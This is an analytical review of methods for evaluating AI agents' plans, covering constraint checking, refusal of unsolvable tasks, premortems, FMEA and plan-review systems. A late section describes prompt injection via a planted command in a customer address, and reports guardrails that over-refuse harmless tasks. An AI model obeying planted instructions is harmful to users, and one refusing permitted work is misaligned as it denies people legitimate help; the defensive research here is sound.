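Some of the unmatched steps that Aghzal and colleagues describe as redundant or spurious may be useful. One of their examples is a fallback search in case the first finds nothing suitable, and another is a check that the right page has loaded. The database plan would have been better with a step like that. A partial match, however, can hide a serious fault. Asked for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, the model planned to filter for cars from before 2015, which drops the lower limit and excludes 2015 itself.

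Replanning is a better reason to distrust similarity to human plans. After one round of replanning, full matches fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL, yet Aghzal and colleagues report that replanning substantially improved task success. The revised plans may have differed more from the human ones because the agent had learned something about the website, or because it left out steps it had already completed.

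GPT-5 nano drafted the reference plans, wrote the plans under test and served as the evaluator, so its tendencies could affect every stage. Larger models may also produce steps closer in size to people's.

### Grading by whether the plan would work

The Agent Planning Benchmark (Sun et al., June 2026) instead asks judges to assess whether a plan would solve the task, however little it resembles the reference plan. The judge sees the reference as one example of a valid solution and has to work out whether a different plan would also succeed. A different order of steps is an error only if it creates a real defect, such as a missing prerequisite or a step that uses a result the agent does not have yet. By this standard, the direct copy should pass and the early deletion should fail.

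This kind of grading can also catch faults inside a step. In one task, a user wants to buy toy cars for three nephews so that each gets the same number, which may mean buying more than the picture shows. GPT-5's plan included a step to work out how many extra cars were needed, but then calculated the price from the original number, so the answer would have been wrong. A scorer that matched steps by type would have missed this error because the plan had all the right steps in a sensible order.

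The benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 domains:

- 1,109 ask for a complete plan.
- 900 give the model a partly finished trajectory and ask for the next one, two or three actions.
- 1,500 add irrelevant tools.
- 300 involve a broken tool.
- 400 have no solution.

The tasks come from five existing datasets and from real use of an online agent platform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the tasks from four of the datasets to make them harder. For example, a question about the price of the beer on a restaurant table became a request for an itemised bill with tax, a service charge and a three-way split, and the solution grew from 5 steps to 11. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of the 1,109 whole-plan tasks, and a third settled disagreements.

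Besides the yes-or-no verdict on correctness, the judge gives a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and marks any of six types of error:

1. The model misunderstands the goal.
2. It leaves out part of the task or, in next-step tasks, stops too early.
3. It violates a constraint.
4. It makes a logic error, such as a missing prerequisite or circular reasoning.
5. It misuses a tool.
6. It invents a tool, a fact or a result.

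A plan can contain several of these six faults, so the judge must check for all of them even after finding one. Four of them correspond roughly to the qualities of a good decomposition. Step size and harmless but needless steps have no categories of their own.

### How far to trust the judge

Gemini 3 Pro judged the plans. On 720 outputs that the researchers had graded by hand, its verdicts on correctness matched theirs 92.2% of the time. It accepted 97.1% of the outputs they considered correct, and 90.1% of those it accepted were correct. These percentages imply that it accepted about 44 of the 307 faulty outputs, or one in seven, which is the error rate that matters most when deciding whether a plan may run.

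Grading by solvability did not entirely remove the penalty for originality. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly rejected about 4 of 54 correct solutions that differed from the reference, compared with about 4 of 213 that followed it. These numbers are small, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern as the judge, accepting 96.3% of the solutions that differed from the reference and 90.1% of those that followed it. Gemini also showed little sign of favouring its own plans. It overrated them by 3.3 percentage points relative to the human graders, but overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 6.7.

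Without the reference plan, Gemini's agreement with people fell from 92.2% to 80.8%. An agent starting a new task has no reference plan, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well such a judge would perform before a real task.

### Irrelevant tools and needless steps

Real agents often have access to many tools that are irrelevant to their task. To test whether this affects planning, Sun and colleagues added two, four, six, eight or ten such tools to each of 150 whole-plan tasks and 150 next-step tasks. They deliberately chose tempting tools, such as one for fetching a company's logo in a task about share prices.

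| Model | Whole plans: before | Whole plans: after | Next steps: before | Next steps: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | 86.7% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 21.4% | 73.3% | 69.6% |

GPT-5 lost 22 points on whole plans but less than 7 on next steps. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the many tool choices in a complete plan, which make at least one bad choice more likely as the number of available tools grows. A bad choice can spoil the later steps.

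Part of the fall comes from the marking rule, which counts any use of an added tool as an error, even if the plan would still reach the goal. In a task about invasive clownfish, GPT-5's plan failed because it called a tool that looks up the species' classification. The call may have wasted time, but it is hard to see how it would have ruined the result. GPT-5 used added tools 115 times over roughly 750 whole plans, so the rule could explain at most about 15 of the 22 points. The rest suggests that the added tools also led to other mistakes.

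All twelve models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest agents of late 2026 may be much harder to distract. It makes sense to test an agent with all the tools it will have in use, because testing it with fewer could make its plans look better than they will be.

Assigning costs to tools is a fairer way to penalise needless steps. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave every tool a price and added some tools that combined several steps more cheaply and others that were overpriced or redundant. They told the models to minimise the total cost and told the judge to accept any cheaper plan that would work. On tasks that all five models in this test solved, Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans cost an average of 16.15 and Gemini 3 Pro's cost 12.94. Claude's plans were equally correct but cost about 25% more, a difference that the yes-or-no verdict would not show.

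### Where the models went wrong

On the 300 tasks that appeared in both forms, models averaged 76.1% on next steps and 42.3% on whole plans, even though the judge was stricter about next steps, where it had to treat any doubt as an error. The gap was much smaller for stronger models. GPT-5 scored 87.3% on next steps and 80.0% on whole plans, while GPT-4o scored 73.7% and 27.7%.

Every model did worse when planning even slightly further ahead. GPT-5's success rate fell from 87.3% for one action to 77.7% for two and 67.3% for three, although here too a longer answer gave the judge more chances to find a fault.

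Task length had little effect on the best model, GPT-5, which produced correct whole plans for between 73% and 78% of tasks in every length band, from five steps or fewer to more than 20. GPT-4o's rate fell from 36% in the shortest band to 4% in the longest. The shortest and longest bands had only 36 and 52 tasks, but the gap between the models is large enough that the difficulty with longer plans in the contact-centre study may partly reflect the models it tested.

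The types of error also changed as the models improved. The following shares of whole plans contained each fault.

| Error | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete plan | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Logic error | 36.4% | 6.3% |
| Tool misuse | 15.2% | 2.3% |
| Invented tool, fact or result | 9.3% | 3.8% |

GPT-4o often divided goals into steps badly, leaving out subtasks or putting them together illogically. GPT-5 rarely made either mistake. Its most common fault by far was breaking a constraint.

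## Checking whether the plan respects its constraints

The conditions on the database move need different kinds of checks. The rule that the data may be kept only on EU servers applies to each step separately. Step 2 of the agent's plan sends the addresses to a US-hosted service, so an evaluator could reject the plan after reading that step alone.

The $200 limit applies to the total. Suppose the export costs $25, the cleaning $150 and the import $40. Each step is under the limit, but together they cost $215. The agent's plan contains no prices, so nobody can check this limit without looking them up.

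Whether the plan stays within the 10-minute limit on downtime depends on the order of its steps. Deleting a table takes seconds, and the import, which takes about 25 minutes, causes no downtime as long as the application can still use the old table. The plan breaks the limit because it deletes the old table in step 3 but doesn't switch the application over until step 5, so the application has no table during the whole import. Moving the deletion to the end would leave almost no downtime.

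The user also never said that no record may be lost, because anyone moving a database would take that for granted. Moving the deletion to the end puts this unstated constraint at risk. The application now keeps using the old table during the import, so any change a customer makes after the export will be missing from the new database. The agent could block changes to the old table for a few minutes, copy over whatever had changed since the export, and then switch the application. That may use up some of the permitted downtime, so a plan repaired to meet one constraint has to be checked against the others again.

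### Turning a request into checks

Madmoni, Zait and colleagues (2024), in *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, describe a simple procedure in which the evaluator lists the constraints in the user's request, checks the response against each one separately and then combines the verdicts. They recommend it for constraints that are well defined, objective and verifiable. "Keep disruption small" would need a specific limit, such as "at most 10 minutes of downtime", to qualify.

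A constraint that is missing from the list won't be checked. Users often add conditions during a conversation, and models tend to lose track of them. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026), 11 models answered 50 questions in a row under constraints on style, format or length. Between the first answer and the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with one constraint and by 63% when the user added two more along the way. Part of the larger fall is expected because the later answers had to satisfy three constraints instead of one. An evaluator should still build the list from the whole conversation, not from the agent's summary of it.

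*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets users write constraints in plain language and mark each one as hard, meaning a plan must never break it, or soft, meaning it is a preference. Lee and colleagues chose these two labels because users of earlier systems had struggled to interpret numerical weights. A language model translates the hard constraints into formal properties for a model checker, and a model judge assesses the soft ones.

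The formal properties use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes how facts may change over a sequence of states. It can express several kinds of rule that matter for the database move:

- Something must always hold: the data is always on EU servers.
- One thing must come before another: a verified copy exists before the agent deletes the old table.
- Something must eventually happen: the agent eventually deletes the export file.

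Plain LTL deals with order and not with minutes, so the downtime limit also needs an estimate of how long each step takes.

Other formal languages can also express constraints. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) compares LTL with code for a constraint solver and with PDDL3, a version of PDDL that can express conditions on the whole course of a plan. In *LexiCon* (2025), the constraints are part of the planning problem, so the verifier that simulates each action also rejects any action that breaks one. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) turns each constraint on a trip into a separate condition that must be met before the plan can advance.

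For the database move, the finished list could look like this:

| Constraint | Depends on | Check | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only on EU servers | Each step | Look up where every server and service is located | Code |
| Cost under $200 | The total | Add up the prices of all steps | Code, once somebody supplies the prices |
| At most 10 minutes of downtime | Order and timing | Add up the time during which the application has no usable table | Code, once somebody supplies the durations |
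| No record lost | Nothing in the request | Look for a step that copies late changes and a verified copy before the deletion | A judge or a person to notice the need, then code |

Code is usually a better checker than a model judge when the necessary data exist. In *OpenComputer* (2026), code and a model judge graded 120 finished computer tasks using the same checklists. The code matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. Code may have less of an advantage on plans, because there is no final state to inspect before a plan runs. Part of the code's success in *OpenComputer* came from inspecting the state of the software after each task, while the judge had to work from screenshots and the agent's trace.

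### Constraints met and plans that meet them all

The usual way to score constraints comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark of trip planning. Suppose that nₚ constraints apply to plan p and that the plan meets mₚ of them. Two different rates follow:

Share of constraints met (micro pass rate) = Σ mₚ / Σ nₚ

Share of plans meeting all constraints (macro pass rate) = number of plans with mₚ = nₚ / number of plans

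If ten plans each meet nine of their ten constraints, the share of constraints met is 90%, but the share of plans that meet all their constraints is zero. The second figure is the one that matters when deciding whether to let a plan run, because a database move that stays within the budget and the downtime limit but loses records is still a failure.

Small error rates add up quickly. If a plan has ten independent constraints and a 95% chance of meeting each one, it has about a 60% chance of meeting them all (0.95¹⁰). For 95% of plans to meet all ten, each constraint would have to be met about 99.5% of the time. Real constraints are rarely independent. If each is still met 95% of the time, the share of plans that meet all ten could be as high as 95%, if the same 5% of plans broke all ten, or as low as 50%, if no plan broke more than one.

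TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent searches a database of nearly four million records for flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, and then writes an itinerary. The user sets up to five kinds of constraint: budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. The itinerary must also meet eight common-sense constraints that the request doesn't state. For example, the traveller should not eat at the same restaurant twice, and a stay must be at least as long as the accommodation's minimum. A language model converts the itinerary into a fixed structure, and scripts check it against the constraints.

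GPT-4-Turbo met every constraint on only 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests. When it was given the necessary information and only had to plan, the rate rose to 4.4%. In that setting it met 80.6% of the common-sense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight of them. Multiplying the pass rates of the eight constraints gives roughly 12%, which is close to 15.2%, so failures on different constraints were roughly independent.

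Xie and colleagues single out the budget and the minimum stay as constraints that require the agent to consider several days at once. Even with all the information supplied, 25% to 37% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans stayed within budget and 29% to 37% respected the minimum stay, depending on the difficulty of the request. But the need to consider several days can't explain all the failures, because room rules such as "no pets" concern a single booking, and the model respected those only 32% to 44% of the time.

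Results on TravelPlanner have improved greatly since then. *AutoRefine* (2026), which turns earlier trajectories into reusable skills, rules and sub-agents, passed 145 of the 180 validation tasks (80.6%), including 48 of the 60 hardest. Without the skills, it passed 60.6%. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, reports 36.8% on requests with five or more constraints, against 2.1% for a ReAct agent. Both are elaborate systems built around a model, and some of the improvement may come from tailoring them to the benchmark's fixed set of 13 known constraints.

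A newer benchmark, *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is much harder for agents without such help. It gave 15 models the same simple agent design and 533 solvable trips to plan. Code checks up to nine aspects of each plan, such as whether every hotel exists, whether the traveller can get from one place to the next in time and whether the total fits the budget. GPT-5.6 did best, passing every check on 46.2% of the trips, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 17.1%. The median was 6.6%, and the weakest model never succeeded. The comparison did not include Anthropic's Claude models.

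Unstated needs were the biggest obstacle. GPT-5.6 failed to meet them fully on 53.7% of the tasks where they applied, while its next most common failure, impossible travel times, affected 13.3%. So that code could check for these needs, Qi and colleagues defined 13 types of traveller, such as people with children or disabled travellers, and listed suitable facilities for each. The request mentions the type of traveller but not the facilities, and the bookings in each city must offer at least one of them.

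Every solvable task has a reference plan, checked by people, that gets full marks. This proves that an itinerary can satisfy the lists, but not that the lists capture what real travellers want or that a sensible planner would guess what is on them. Qi and colleagues therefore go a bit too far when they conclude that any lost marks are the agent's fault and not a result of overly strict scoring. The 53.7% probably reflects both neglect of travellers' needs and disagreement about what those needs are. Losing customer records is a clearer failure, since no user would want it.

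### How well language models judge constraints

Madmoni and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on 405 constraints, which people had labelled as satisfied or violated by meal plans, daily schedules and workout plans. One constraint required at least 150 grams of protein a day, so the judge had to find every food item, add up the protein for each day and compare the totals with the minimum. Some plans contained misleading claims, such as an opening line that gave the total as 2,000 calories a day when the meals came to more. The researchers prompted the judges to be sceptical and do their own calculations.

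GPT-4o was right 97.0% of the time, followed by Llama 3 70B at 90.6%. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, was right 68.2% of the time. In the four models whose mistakes the researchers examined, at least three quarters of the errors were in reasoning, such as overlooking a relevant item. The rest were in arithmetic, so giving the judge a calculator would have fixed at most a quarter of the errors.

Madmoni and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o was much more accurate on satisfied constraints than on violated ones. They base this on F1 scores, which tend to be higher for the more common label, and 241 of the 405 constraints were satisfied. The published scores imply that Llama 3 70B did about equally well on both, catching 150 of the 164 violations (91%) and confirming 217 of the satisfied constraints (90%). Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at confirming satisfied constraints (92%) than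 at catching violations (83%). GPT-4o missed nine violations (about 5%).

The test made the judge's job easier in two ways. The judge was given each constraint, so it could not fail by overlooking one in the request. It was also supposed to accept the basic figures in the plan. In the database move, such a judge would accept the plan's figure of 25 minutes for the import without checking it.

Canaverde and colleagues provide newer results, though not for plans. For each of 500 pairs of a constraint and a task, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it. Four judges caught between 98.1% and 98.8% of the violations but confirmed only 84.9% to 91.1% of the satisfied constraints. The violations were deliberate, so they were probably easier to spot than a budget overrun spread across twelve bookings. Some of the apparent false alarms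 may have been real violations, because the researchers manually checked only a subset of the answers.

False alarms matter more when a plan has many constraints. If a judge confirms each satisfied constraint 91% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass a plan that satisfies all ten of its constraints only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰). *OpenComputer* shows a similar effect: its judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 79% of whole tasks. Averaging several judges, as *AdaPlanBench* (2026) does with three, can reduce random errors but not errors that all the judges share. Using code to check every constraint it can handle helps more, because the judge then has fewer constraints to check.

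In the Agent Planning Benchmark, a judge checks whether models follow all the constraints. The table shows how often models broke at least one constraint when writing a complete plan and when choosing their next one to three actions.

| Model | Whole plans with a violation | Next steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.4% | 3.9% |
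| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 50.0% | 9.9% |

Sun and colleagues judged 25.5% of GPT-5's whole plans incorrect, so constraint violations may have affected nearly two thirds of its failures. All five models broke constraints far more often in whole plans than in next steps. This fits the idea that totals and order are harder to get right than single actions, but the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. The category covers instructions in the system prompt as well as limits on money, time or location.

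### Asking, refusing and assuming

Sometimes no plan can satisfy every constraint, or the request leaves out something the agent needs. To test whether models notice, Sun and colleagues changed 100 solvable tasks in four ways to make the benchmark's 400 unsolvable ones. The figures below are the percentage of these unsolvable tasks that each model refused.

| Model | Contradictory constraints | Missing information | Removed tool | Missing image |
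|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models detect explicit contradictions more easily than gaps in the request. However, many of their "contradictory" tasks contain no contradiction in the ordinary sense. In one of the examples they used as a pattern, the request is to click a button only if a session is active, but it also states that the session server is down. For missing information, a typical request asks the agent to find "the specific restaurant we discussed in the morning meeting", as if the agent had been there. GPT-5's 80% and 40% may therefore mostly reflect how openly the request states the problem.

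Refusal is also an odd standard for the restaurant request, because a good assistant would simply ask which restaurant the user meant.

TREK includes 267 impossible trips, where the request names a hotel or other item that does not exist, requires a flight that nobody operates, or sets a budget below the lowest possible cost. An agent gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason, which GPT-5.6 did on 97.0% of these trips. An agent can find all three problems by searching the database, but it can't find constraints that aren't recorded there, such as something said in a meeting. Refusal rates should also be compared with success on solvable tasks, because an agent that refused every task would refuse all the impossible ones.

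Choosing the right response seems to be a separate skill from planning. *Trip+* (2026) found that models still make mistakes when deciding whether to plan, ask a question or report that a trip is impossible. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the plans that best met the hard constraints, but the much smaller Gemma 4 31B had the highest response accuracy.

It makes sense for the agent to ask the user a question when only the user knows the answer and a wrong guess could do lasting damage. In the database move, the agent might ask whether it counts as downtime if customers can read their records but not change them for a few minutes. The answer determines how long the agent may block new changes while it copies the remaining ones. Asking about everything would be safe but nearly useless, because the user would end up doing the planning.

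Refusal makes sense when the constraints can't all be met. Suppose blocked changes do count as downtime and copying the late changes takes 15 minutes. If there is no faster method, the agent should report that the 10-minute limit conflicts with keeping every record, so the user can decide what to relax. Lee and colleagues' hard and soft labels would help here by marking which constraints the user had already described as flexible.

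For smaller uncertainties, the agent can choose a reasonable value and write the assumption into the plan. The evaluator can then check the assumption or ask the user to confirm it. The estimate of "about 25 minutes" for the import is one such assumption. The agent could test it by importing 1,000 records into a scratch table before it touches the live one.

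## Judging whether the plan foresees what could go wrong

Suppose the agent repairs the database plan so that it copies late changes, verifies the copy and switches the application over before it deletes the old table. As written, the plan now meets every constraint, but the import could still stop halfway, or customers could change more records than the agent expected. An evaluator also has to check what the agent has prepared in case a step goes wrong.

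For each serious failure, a good plan includes a trigger (the event or threshold at which the agent must leave the normal steps), a way to notice it, a fallback, and the point after which the fallback no longer works.

| | Import stops halfway | Customers edit records during the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No new records arrive for two minutes, or the import ends with fewer than 40,000 | Any record in the old table changes after the export |
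| Way to notice it | Count the records in the new table every minute | Compare each record's last-modified time with the time of the export |
| Fallback | Empty the new table and import again, or stay on the old database and try another night | Block changes briefly, copy the late ones and compare the two tables before switching |
| Point of no return | The deletion of the old table | The first change that a customer saves in the new database |

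A stopped import is easy to notice, and it does little harm while the application still uses the old table. But if the agent restarts the import without emptying the new table, records from the first attempt may end up in it twice. The agent's original plan left nothing to fall back on because of its early deletion.

Lost edits are harder to notice because no step fails. The import finishes, the application runs, and a customer finds out a week later that her new address is gone. The move also becomes hard to reverse before the old table is deleted. Once customers are saving changes in the new database, going back to the old table would lose those changes unless the agent copied them back first. An evaluator who looked only for destructive commands would miss this, since switching the application back takes seconds.

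A line such as "handle any errors that arise" contains none of the four entries. A fallback can also be impossible to carry out, and a plan validator can check for that if it starts from the state after the failure. For example, if the old table has been deleted and the new one is half full, "return to the old table" has an unmet precondition because the old table no longer exists.

No agent can prepare for every failure, so it has to work out which ones are worth preparing for. Project managers and engineers had methods for doing this long before AI agents existed.

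### Imagining that the plan has already failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts this with an ordinary critique, which asks what might go wrong. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and each member independently writes down reasons for the failure. The members then take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

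According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. If a team would normally name ten reasons, the result suggests that it would name thirteen, and the extra three could be far-fetched. The study therefore supports a weaker claim than the often-repeated one in Klein's article, which says the research found that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

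Two later experiments in the same review tested premortems directly. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did, which helps only if the plan deserved less confidence.

In a more useful experiment from 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Some teams held a premortem and the others brainstormed. Experts who did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams listed more risks that were both creative and plausible, and made more effective changes to the plan. The premortem teams also identified more of the hard-to-predict problems from the real project behind the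 scenario. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes at most 25 teams.

EFCOG, an association of contractors at US energy facilities, reviewed 39 real premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and also judged the method favourably, although the reviewers use it themselves.

An evaluator could adapt the premortem for an agent by telling a language model that the database move has failed and customers have lost data, then asking for the reasons. Several separate calls could replace the team members who write alone. However, the evidence above comes from people, and some of the benefit may not carry over. Klein argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning. A language model doesn't risk annoying a project manager, but it may go along with a plan for other reasons, especially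 if it wrote the plan itself.

### Ranking failures step by step

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in engineering, starts from the steps of a plan instead of its failed result. For each step, engineers list the ways it can go wrong, the likely causes, the effects and any existing checks. They then give every failure mode three ranks from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how hard the failure would be to notice in time. The product of the ranks is the risk priority number:

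RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The ranks in this example are invented.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' edits during the copy disappear | 7 | 9 | 8 | 504 |
| Import stops halfway while the old table is still in use | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Agent deletes the old table while the new copy is incomplete | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

Ranking the lost edits first seems right. But the other two failures get the same number, even though one delays the move and the other could destroy the only complete set of records.

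Ranks only give an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rank gives a number with no clear meaning. Lowering the occurrence rank from 2 to 1 halves the RPN, while lowering it from 10 to 9 reduces the RPN by only a tenth, regardless of how much the actual probability changes. The scale is also coarser than it looks, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ranks produce only 120 different products.

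A safer rule is to require a fallback for every failure above a certain severity and use the other ranks to order the rest. Multiplication makes sense when real quantities are available. If 2% of imports stop halfway and each stoppage costs $50 of staff time, the expected cost is $1 per import. An agent planning an unfamiliar job rarely has such figures, so its occurrence ranks are mostly guesses.

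FMEA also tends to overlook failures, such as the lost edits, that come from a missing step. A premortem that starts from "customers lost their changes" is more likely to find the missing step.

### Preparing another action in advance

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*, built an agent that prepares alternatives to each action before taking it:

1. The model divides the task into subtasks.
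2. For the current subtask, the model chooses an action. A follow-up prompt then reads "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:", and the model supplies one or more alternatives.
3. The agent stores these actions in a stack, with the original choice on top, and carries out the top one.
4. The model checks whether the result fits the subtask. If it does, the agent continues. Otherwise the agent returns to the earlier state and tries the next action in the stack.
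5. If the stack is empty and the task is still unfinished, the model writes a new plan with the help of its notes.

In one task, the agent has to find the colour of a picture frame that a customer bought in a particular month. If there are three orders from that month, the agent opens one and keeps the other two in reserve.

This gives the agent a fallback and, in step 4, a way to notice that it needs one. But the follow-up prompt doesn't require the model to say what could go wrong or identify a step it can't undo. The design also depends on the agent being able to go back. On a shopping site, the agent can usually reload an earlier page and, if the page has changed, look for the matching button, but after it deletes a table, it has nothing to reload. Someone who approves the plan at the start also never sees the alternatives, because the agent prepares each set just before acting.

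The researchers tested the agent with GPT-4 on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites. They compared it with an agent that planned and acted without considering alternatives, and with their own version of LATS, a tree search that samples several possible actions directly.

| | Plan and act | LATS | Devil's Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 19.8% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Plan revisions per task | 2.03 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
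| Actions in the first attempt | 4.01 | 6.08 | 6.39 |

The lead over LATS is six or seven tasks, which could easily be chance. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3.5%, which matches neither of the gaps in the table. The 45% fall in plan revisions relative to LATS is clearer, although the agent took slightly more actions in each attempt. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra calls to the model take a lot of time and computing power.

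The paper has no ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The comparison with LATS is the closest thing to one, since both agents could backtrack and used the same prompts for planning, acting and checking. The follow-up question seems to have reduced replanning somewhat but added little or nothing to the success rate.

### Criticising a plan with past errors

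PreFlect, by contrast, reviews a whole plan before the agent begins to carry it out. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, first built a list of common planning errors. They ran an agent three times on each of a set of research questions and kept the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. A language model compared the good and bad attempts to find planning mistakes that explained the difference, and then merged similar mistakes. After the researchers removed categories that were too narrow, three remained:

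- The plan does not verify that an answer meets every condition in the question.
- The plan relies on an unsuitable tool.
- The plan checks the content of a source too superficially.

Each entry describes an error and gives examples of an attempt that failed because of it and one that avoided it. When the agent writes a plan for a new task, a reviewer checks the plan against this list, considering the available tools and anything the agent has already tried. If the reviewer finds an error, the agent revises the plan. The agent can also replan when it gets stuck, and the new plan goes through the same review.

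One task asked for the meaning of a symbol on a website that had gone offline. After 14 steps of failed searches, the agent planned to find an archived picture of the site's banner. The reviewer pointed out that the agent's tool for visiting pages could not retrieve images. The agent changed the plan to read the text of the archived page and found the answer three steps later. The correction was partly hindsight, because the agent already had plenty of evidence that its earlier approach wasn't working.

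The main test used GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants in which many questions require web searches. With GPT-4.1, PreFlect raised the number of correct answers from 76 of 165 (46.06%) to 96 (58.18%). Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on its failures and tries again, reached 82 (49.70%). PreFlect also produced 15 more correct answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 more when the researchers added it to a different agent system, so the overall improvement is probably real. PreFlect raised the cost of the GPT-4.1 run from $46.31 to $54.48.

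The ablations make it harder to say how much foresight contributed.

| GPT-4.1 on GAIA | Correct answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.06% | 76 |
| Reviewer and replanning, without the error list | 50.30% | 83 |
| Reviewer and error list, without replanning during the task | 51.52% | 85 |
| Full system | 58.18% | 96 |

The version without replanning best measures foresight alone, and it answered nine more questions correctly than the plain agent. Restoring replanning added another eleven. Nine of those eleven were among the easiest questions, where an agent should least need to recover from surprises. Each version answered each question only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

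The reviewer flagged 74.44% of the plans as risky. Nearly two thirds of the errors it found involved unverified conditions, and almost all the rest involved tools. Wang, Cao and colleagues treat these figures as evidence that most of the agent's plans had critical errors, but they don't report how many flagged plans would have failed without revision. The plain agent answered 46% of the questions correctly, so some of the warnings may have been false alarms.

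An error list only helps with the kinds of mistake it contains. The three categories come from research questions, and none of them concerns irreversible actions, although "unverified conditions" might lead a reviewer to notice that the plan doesn't check the copy. A company that had kept records of its own failed migrations could use them to build a better list for database work.

### Checking proposed steps for harm

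Some failures come from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a customer could include in their address a command to email the whole table to a stranger. The user's task is still legitimate, so the best response is to ignore the planted instruction and continue with the move.

TRIAD, a system by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, is designed for such cases. Before each tool call, a guardrail model reads the user's request, the history, the list of tools, and the agent's next action with its short explanation. It writes a brief analysis and gives one of three answers:

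- Proceed: the agent takes the action.
- Update: the agent revises the step using the analysis, and the guardrail checks it again, up to a limit of three attempts.
- Refuse: the agent declines the task and makes no more tool calls.

The guardrail is a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which the researchers trained on safety analyses written by GPT-5.4. They tested it with four agents on 2,040 combinations of a legitimate task and an attack, with the planted instruction either in the user's request or in a tool's result. The table averages the results across the four agents and both locations of the planted instruction.

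| | No guardrail | Untrained guardrail model | Trained guardrail model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 74.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| User's tasks completed | 28.5% | 26.4% | 68.6% |
| Runs with a refusal | 5.3% | 56.9% | 20.4% |

The untrained model stopped slightly more attacks, but largely by making agents abandon the user's task. Training taught the guardrail to choose "update" more often. Repeated revisions were rare, as 93.4% of "update" answers led to "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check.

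False alarms were still common. On AgentHarm, a benchmark with both harmful and harmless tasks, agents without a guardrail refused at most 4% of the harmless tasks. With TRIAD, they refused between 12.5% and 19.3%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the agent. Qwen3-32B's refusals of harmful tasks rose from 11% to 89%. GPT-5.1's rose only from 77% to 81%, while its refusals of harmless tasks rose from 4% to 14%. TRIAD also increased Qwen3-32B's average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

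TRIAD checks whether a proposed step is harmful or departs from the user's request, but not whether the step might fail by accident, so it could easily let an agent start the import with no fallback.

### Noticing a risk and changing the plan

A warning is useful only if the agent acts on it. Before building TRIAD, Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested several existing guardrails against prompt injections and found that they detected 58.57% of the attacks on average. When the guardrails detected an attack, they stopped it less than 38% of the time, and the agent went on to complete the user's task in fewer than 3% of those cases.

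People also list risks without acting on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed 68 people in ten teams during a year-long project. In their premortems, the teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons the project might fail and 16.7 ways to reduce those risks. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, for example because they had too many levels, but few teams simplified their designs when they revised their plans.

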